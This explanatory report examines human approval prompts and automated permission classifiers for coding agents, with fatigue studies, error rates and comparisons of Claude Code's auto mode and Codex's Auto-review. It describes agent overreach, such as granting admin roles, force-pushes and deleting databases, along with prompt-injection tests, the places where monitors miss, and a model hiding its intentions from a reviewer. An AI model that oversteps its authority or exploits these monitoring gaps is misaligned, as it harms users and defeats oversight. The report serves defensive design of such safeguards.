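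The fall from 17% to 5% fits the older research on warnings, but tiredness may not explain all of it. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the later group may have contained more people who were careless from the start.

Anthropic also does not say how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers refused in these sessions. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company has an interest in the result too, since it published the experiment when it made the classifier the default for several of its paid plans.

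Anthropic supports the result with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, and those with riskier projects may have preferred to approve each step themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

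The experiment also tested only people answering a stream of routine requests, so it provides little evidence about how well a finance manager would judge three payment requests a day, each on a screen that names the supplier and the amount. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows each one matters.

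### What approval rates can show

Before the experiment, the main evidence of approval fatigue was that people approve nearly every request. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. The company thinks the higher figure suggests that many users click without reading, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

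If most requests are safe, even a careful person will approve nearly all of them. Suppose a share *p* of requests is harmful, and a user refuses a share *r* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The approval rate is then 1 − *pr* − (1 − *p*)*f*. With invented values of 1% for *p* and 2% for *f*, a user who catches 90% of the harmful requests approves 97.1% of all requests, and one who catches only 10% approves 97.9%. The approval rate barely distinguishes the two users, which is why the experiment needed a planted dangerous command.

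The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people read the plans, but many rejections probably come from disagreement about how to do the job, so it does not show that users would notice a dangerous step.

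Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any code in a language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. About 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 97% approval rate excludes actions that skip the prompt.

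Experienced users often approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted Claude in roughly 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber sees a deliberate change of strategy, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses how little the interruptions increased.

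Neither reading establishes that the interruptions come in time. A user who watches the agent can stop a misguided code rewrite partway through, but cannot recall an email the agent has sent. Anthropic also warns that this kind of supervision depends on technical skill and attention, and is unlikely to work well when a user runs several agents at once.

### Studies by independent researchers

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, a category that would cover many calls to tool servers.

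Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The share was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%). Differences in how much the developers used agents did not explain this gap, and a survey cannot show its cause. Wu and colleagues point out that a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action, so these figures do not count mistakes.

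Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

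Saving attention for the riskiest requests is sensible, but people have to recognise a request as risky before they give it a closer look. Someone who is skimming may not, which might explain why testers approved plainly dangerous commands. The practitioners' idea of risk is also incomplete. 98% of them were more willing to grant read-only access, yet a prompt injection that steals data begins by having the agent read it.

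People can do much better when they understand the request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions. Each action was described in plain language with details such as the recipient or the amount. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

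Participants who had to decide on every action refused about 60% of the seven unrequested actions and approved about 94% of the necessary ones, so they could tell the two kinds apart, but not reliably. Only 12% refused to let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

The 60% is not directly comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, because the people, requests and task length differed. Nobody in the simulation had real money or data at stake. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions each, too few to reveal much about fatigue, and spent only about eight seconds on each one.

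A second group in the same study comes closest to the case Anthropic did not test. These participants saw only ten requests, chosen by a model, which included all seven unrequested actions. They refused about 54% of the seven, so showing fewer requests brought no visible improvement. Yan does not report a statistical test of the difference between the groups, and a cut from 18 requests to ten is small. Whether people judge better when an agent asks five times a day instead of two hundred remains untested.

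### Fewer requests and better rules

A sandbox can remove most approval requests while still restricting what the agent can do. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use. The user has to decide only when a shell command tries to reach something outside the sandbox.

The figure measures interruptions, not safety, and comes from the company that makes the product. Removing prompts is safe only if the agent cannot escape the sandbox and the sandbox contains nothing that the agent must not damage. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover local MCP servers, so their calls still need separate limits.

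Showing people fewer approval prompts will not be enough if they judge the remaining ones badly. About five in six of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. The remaining prompts therefore have to look different from routine ones and give people something they can judge.

Standing rules also reduce the number of requests, but many people avoid setting a firm one. Yan asked a third group to set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, a higher share than in either of the other groups. The comparison is rough because this group saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them, but it suggests that choosing "ask" offers little protection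 unless people consider the later request carefully. Someone who is sure that an agent should never read private messages is better off choosing "never".

Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals and offer a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. That is a good reason not to offer the rule mid-session, when a user who has just clicked "approve" 50 times may click it again. A team could instead review the log afterwards and agree on which actions the agent may take without approval.

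Asking users to approve a whole plan can replace some requests to approve single actions, and it is better suited to the problems people notice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and about half because it had changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan lets users correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts work.

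However, a plan cannot show what the agent will encounter later. If the agent reads a prompt injection after the user approves the plan, the user has not approved what the injection leads it to do. Payments, deletions and other serious actions therefore still need their own approval, which the gate ties to the exact details of the action.

### Showing effects instead of commands

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, with some cases in both groups. A person may therefore read a prompt and still lack the information to answer it. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The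 paper covers only cases in which something went wrong, so it cannot show how often approvals fail.

The same command can be safe in one project and disastrous in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What `clean` deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so someone who sees only the command cannot tell what it will remove. In one project it removes only the build files, and in another it removes the source code and the project's entire history.

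The Caper system first runs a command in a sandbox without network access. It then produces a short report of which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which addresses it tried to contact. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the sandbox to its earlier state.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command hid something destructive, and on 102 harmless copies of the same tasks. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless copies. The approver was a language model, so the test shows that Caper's report contains useful information, but not that people would use it well. Wu, Wermke and colleagues list as an open question whether a preview of the effects would improve people's decisions or only make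 them more confident.

Regardless of that evidence, a person cannot judge an effect that the approval screen doesn't show. The table shows how a gate could present three requests. The first uses the example from Caper, and the details of the other two are invented.

| Raw request | Readable version |
|---|---|
| `make clean && make` | Deletes all source code and the project's history. The task was to remove build files. |
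| `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` | Permanently deletes 312 temporary files in nine folders. |
| `set_sharing("d-8841", "anyone")` | Lets anyone with the link read "Supplier contracts". Four people can read it now. |

A gate cannot try out the third request in a sandbox, because the document is on someone else's service. It has to look up the document's name and current readers before it asks for approval. It should get these facts directly from the document service, since a malicious tool server could supply false ones. If the gate cannot determine an effect in advance, the screen should show the approver that the effect is unknown.

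Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests also show whether the user can undo the action, and that users be able to refuse a whole approach instead of a single step. A user who refuses only one command may have to notice the same danger again when the agent tries another way. Refusing the approach leads to fewer prompts, but it is still an instruction to the model and does not replace a deny rule or a sandbox.

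### Choosing who approves

Anthropic first relied on approval prompts in Claude Code because most of its users were developers who could read shell commands. It did not expect people who use Claude Cowork for office work to read shell commands, and argues that they should not have to judge a command like the one in the table's second row. When a typical user lacks the expertise to approve an exception, Anthropic wants administrators to set a fixed limit instead.

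*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skill matters in a related task. In the study, 36 programmers reviewed agent-written code that passed the automatic checks but sometimes contained a hidden defect. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. Beginners succeeded in 16.7% of cases, intermediate programmers in 39.1% and advanced programmers in 57.1%. Only six were beginners and seven were advanced, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

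Checking finished code is different from answering a permission prompt, but two of the study's findings matter to anyone who appoints approvers. Participants were highly confident in 79% of the cases in which they missed the defect, so an approver's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. They also took nearly twice as long when they found the defect as when they missed it, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8. Approvers need time as well as knowledge, so a company that expects careful answers has to treat reviewing requests as part of their job.

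Different requests need reviewers with different expertise. A finance manager can recognise a wrong supplier or an implausible amount but may not understand a database change, which should go to the person who runs the database. If nobody available can judge a type of request, the operator should block the action or confine it to a sandbox, because asking for approval would add delay and very little protection.

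An operator can check how well its approvers judge requests by using the method from Anthropic's experiment. The gate occasionally shows an approver a harmful request, which it will never carry out whatever the approver answers, and records the answer. Approvers should know that these tests happen, but not when. Twenty tests would give only a rough estimate of an approver's attention, but they would reveal more about it than thousands of ordinary approvals.

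## Using a classifier to decide which actions need a person

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, Claude Code's permission classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic announced Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, for developers who wanted to leave an agent working on a long task. In this mode, the classifier handles most of the permission prompts. Anthropic has published the classifier's design and error rates, and outside researchers have tested it.

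### From fixed rules to a refusal

Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode stopped it.

Claude Code first checks a call like this against fixed rules, without using a model. According to Anthropic, it applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules, then lets through read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, except sensitive files such as `.mcp.json`. Edits to those files go to the classifier, as does nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to tool servers.

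Allow rules can weaken this safeguard, because a call that matches one normally skips the classifier. In auto mode, Claude Code therefore suspends the broadest rules, such as one that allows every Python command, but keeps narrower ones. If a user has an allow rule for a server's `send_payment` tool, the classifier will not check the payments.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages of checking for the remaining calls. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most calls pass it and run immediately. If the filter flags a call, the same model rereads the same material with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. This second stage needs little extra processing because it can reuse most of the first stage's work.

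The classifier follows written rules, and by default it trusts only the working folder and the online repositories already linked to it. It treats any other destination as external. It also needs clear evidence of the user's consent. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository, but "force-push this branch" does. A few hard limits, such as the one on sending secrets outside the organisation, apply even when the user consents. To take an action that these limits block, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

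When the classifier blocks a call, Claude receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. If the check fails to produce a verdict, Claude Code blocks the call.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and Claude's tool calls, apart from simple lookups such as file searches. Claude Code removes Claude's own messages and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input. This describes the checks that Claude Code itself sends, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the checking.

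Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from the classifier because they could lead it to a bad decision. Claude might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a file certainly belonged to the agent. Without that text, the classifier has to judge the action against what the user wrote.

Most prompt injections enter through tool results. Suppose Claude reads a file with instructions to send the project's passwords to a web address, and then proposes doing so. The classifier is not given the file, so the file's author cannot influence it. It is given the proposed call, and sending passwords to an address the user never mentioned is enough reason to block that call. A separate scan checks tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

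Because the classifier isn't given Claude's messages or the tool results, it sometimes lacks information it needs. If Claude cancels a job called `abc123` that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether Claude looked up the name or invented it. When Anthropic tried including that text, the classifier did worse on cases of overreach. A version that was given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

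The classifier checks the call to a tool server, not what the server does with it. It would not have flagged a call to send a message through the Postmark server that copied users' mail.

### When control returns to a person

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve the next action. If the user does, auto mode resumes. Users cannot change either limit.

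In the March design, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it needed to ask a person, because nobody was there to answer. According to Anthropic, it now refuses the action and lets Claude keep working. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also lets a misled agent keep trying. An operator who prefers the old behaviour can use a hook to count the refusals and stop the run with their own code.

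The thresholds bring in a person after a run of refusals, regardless of how important the action is. If the classifier wrongly allows a production database to be deleted, no person is told beforehand. A user who does get a prompt also has reason to expect a false alarm, because Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems.

Users therefore have to specify the actions that always need a person. Anthropic recommends ask rules for this, because Claude Code applies them before the classifier and prompts the user even in auto mode. A rule for `git push` can miss the same command written with extra options, so a hook that inspects the whole command is safer. The developer of a tool server can also mark a tool as requiring user interaction, and Claude Code then sends calls to that tool straight to the user.

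Telling Claude "wait until I review before deploying" also works, but less reliably, because the classifier looks for that sentence in the conversation each time, and Claude Code may drop the sentence when condensing a long session.

### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of calls. The first was 10,000 ordinary calls that its employees had made in their daily work. The second was 52 cases of overreach from real sessions, in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the request. The third was 1,000 attempts to send data out, which Anthropic generated.

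| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% (850 calls) | 0.4% (40 calls) |
| 52 cases of overreach | Dangerous call allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 attempts to send data out | Dangerous call allowed | 1.8% (18 calls) | 5.7% (57 calls) |

The second stage makes auto mode usable. With the filter alone, a session of 200 ordinary calls would produce about 17 false alarms, close to the limit of 20 at which the prompts return. With both stages, it would produce about one.

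In exchange, the second stage releases some dangerous calls that the filter had caught. The full system missed 17% of the overreach cases, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only overreach that somebody noticed, either when an employee refused the action or when a later check flagged it, so the classifier may do worse on overreach that people overlook.

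In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and does not claim it is good enough for everyone. Auto mode is a large improvement for a user who had turned prompts off, but Anthropic concedes it is "arguably a regression" for one who reads every request carefully.

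These rates are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By late November 2026, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and had many more rules, so today's rates may be quite different.

### Flagged sessions and a commissioned attack test

In the flagged sessions from May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Harm counted as serious if the grading model scored its severity at 7 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Anthropic, the gap held at every level of severity.

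Users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic gives no error rate for the grading model. If the safety system flags auto-mode sessions for slighter reasons, perhaps because they run longer and contain more that could trigger a flag, the extra harmless sessions would lower the auto-mode percentage. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in an ordinary session.

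Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with the classifier off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 if three models each faced all 720 attempts. Because so few attacks succeeded without the classifier, the test is good evidence about the models but little evidence of what the classifier adds.

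The same test is more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has a similar reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with unrestricted access and 5.83% of the time with the reviewer on. OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer before Anthropic published these figures.

Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code's users, but wanted more independent confirmation.

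### Miss rates from outside testers

Miss rates in outside tests range from 7% to 81%, largely because the tests used very different cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest rate, using requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, with a margin of error from 73.8% to 87.4%.

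Part of the cause was that more than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it, and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their result agrees with Anthropic's finding that the classifier's weak point is judging consent. Anthropic has changed the rules since they published in April.

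The lowest miss rate comes from Apollo Research, a safety company that worked with Anthropic. The classifier at first missed 12% of Apollo's attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The 7% includes attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept back. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

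Wu and colleagues, who built Caper, tested auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their results apply more to Anthropic's design than to its product. Harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without approval. In the 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking command hid the harm, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval, a difference that could be due to chance. Both comparisons are rough because the runs without approval also used different agent software.

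A closer comparison kept the agent, the reviewing model and Claude Code the same, and replaced only the built-in classifier with Caper. Harm in the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper's reviewer received the results of a trial run of the command, while the classifier received only the command. Wu and colleagues were testing their own system, but the gap is very large.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

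OpenAI introduced a reviewer for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that approves or refuses requests to leave the sandbox. Actions that the sandbox already permits need no review.

In an example using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, the sandbox permitted 9,280. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users had to answer three requests instead of 720.

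| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions that fixed rules do not settle | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
| The agent's messages | Withheld | Visible messages shown, private reasoning withheld |
| Tool results | Withheld | Shown |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
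| At the limit | Prompts return, or an unattended run continues | The turn ends |

The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Auto-review* as of May 2026. Showing the reviewer tool results lets it check where a detail such as a job name came from, but also exposes it to any hostile text in them. The Trajectory Labs test cannot show whether showing or withholding the results is better, because the two companies' models differ so much in how well they resist attacks without a reviewer.

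For tool servers, Codex uses the tool's labels or the user's settings to decide whether a call needs approval. A dishonest server can mislabel its tools, so a user who doesn't trust a server should set the approval requirement directly.

OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues think most of the additional misses were not serious enough to refuse. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer in their own attack tests. They do not expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees, and they say it would not protect against a model that hid its intentions, because that model could make its requests look harmless.

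### Default settings in late 2026

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the usual setting in about eight months. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still started in Manual mode in late September. In that mode, Claude Code asks a person for approval.

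By late November, auto mode was the default in Claude Code from version 2.1.283 onward, on every plan and provider, for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, reports the same default, based on a check of version 2.1.322 on 12 November.

Two kinds of session still start in Manual mode: unattended runs, started with `claude -p` or through Anthropic's kit for building agents, and sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. In an unattended run nobody is there to ask, so Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the operator has set up a rule or program to approve it. Users can still choose auto mode in both kinds of session, and administrators in any organisation can turn it off.

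An operator who relied on the old prompts should check which mode their sessions now start in. Claude Code generally keeps a default that the user has already set, but an update may have switched people who never set one to auto mode with only a short notice.

### For and against automated approval

One argument for automated approval is that many people click through requests or turn the prompts off, so for these users the classifier replaces a check that was weak or absent. Fatigue does not affect the classifier either, and its block rate in Anthropic's experiment stayed the same in long sessions. Anthropic also reports that business users in auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though the more productive teams may have adopted it first.

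The argument against using a classifier this way is that a miss rate of 17%, or even 7%, is too high for an action that could destroy a company's records. Adding more classifier checks will not help if they all lack the same information. For example, the finance manager who approves a payment may know that the supplier has changed banks or that the company has cancelled the order, while the classifier has only the contents of the conversation.

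These positions mostly concern different actions, so they conflict less than they seem to. People click through requests out of habit when the requests are frequent and routine, and for those requests the evidence favours the classifier, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in the result. Nobody has shown that the classifier does better than an attentive person on rare, serious actions, and Anthropic itself says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

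An operator can let the classifier decide on routine shell commands and web requests, and run them in a sandbox to limit the damage from harmful actions it misses. The few actions that need a person should not depend on the classifier. For the invoice agent, the operator should set an ask rule for `send_payment`, avoid any allow rule that could let other tools on the payments server bypass the classifier, and keep the payment token in a gate outside the agent.
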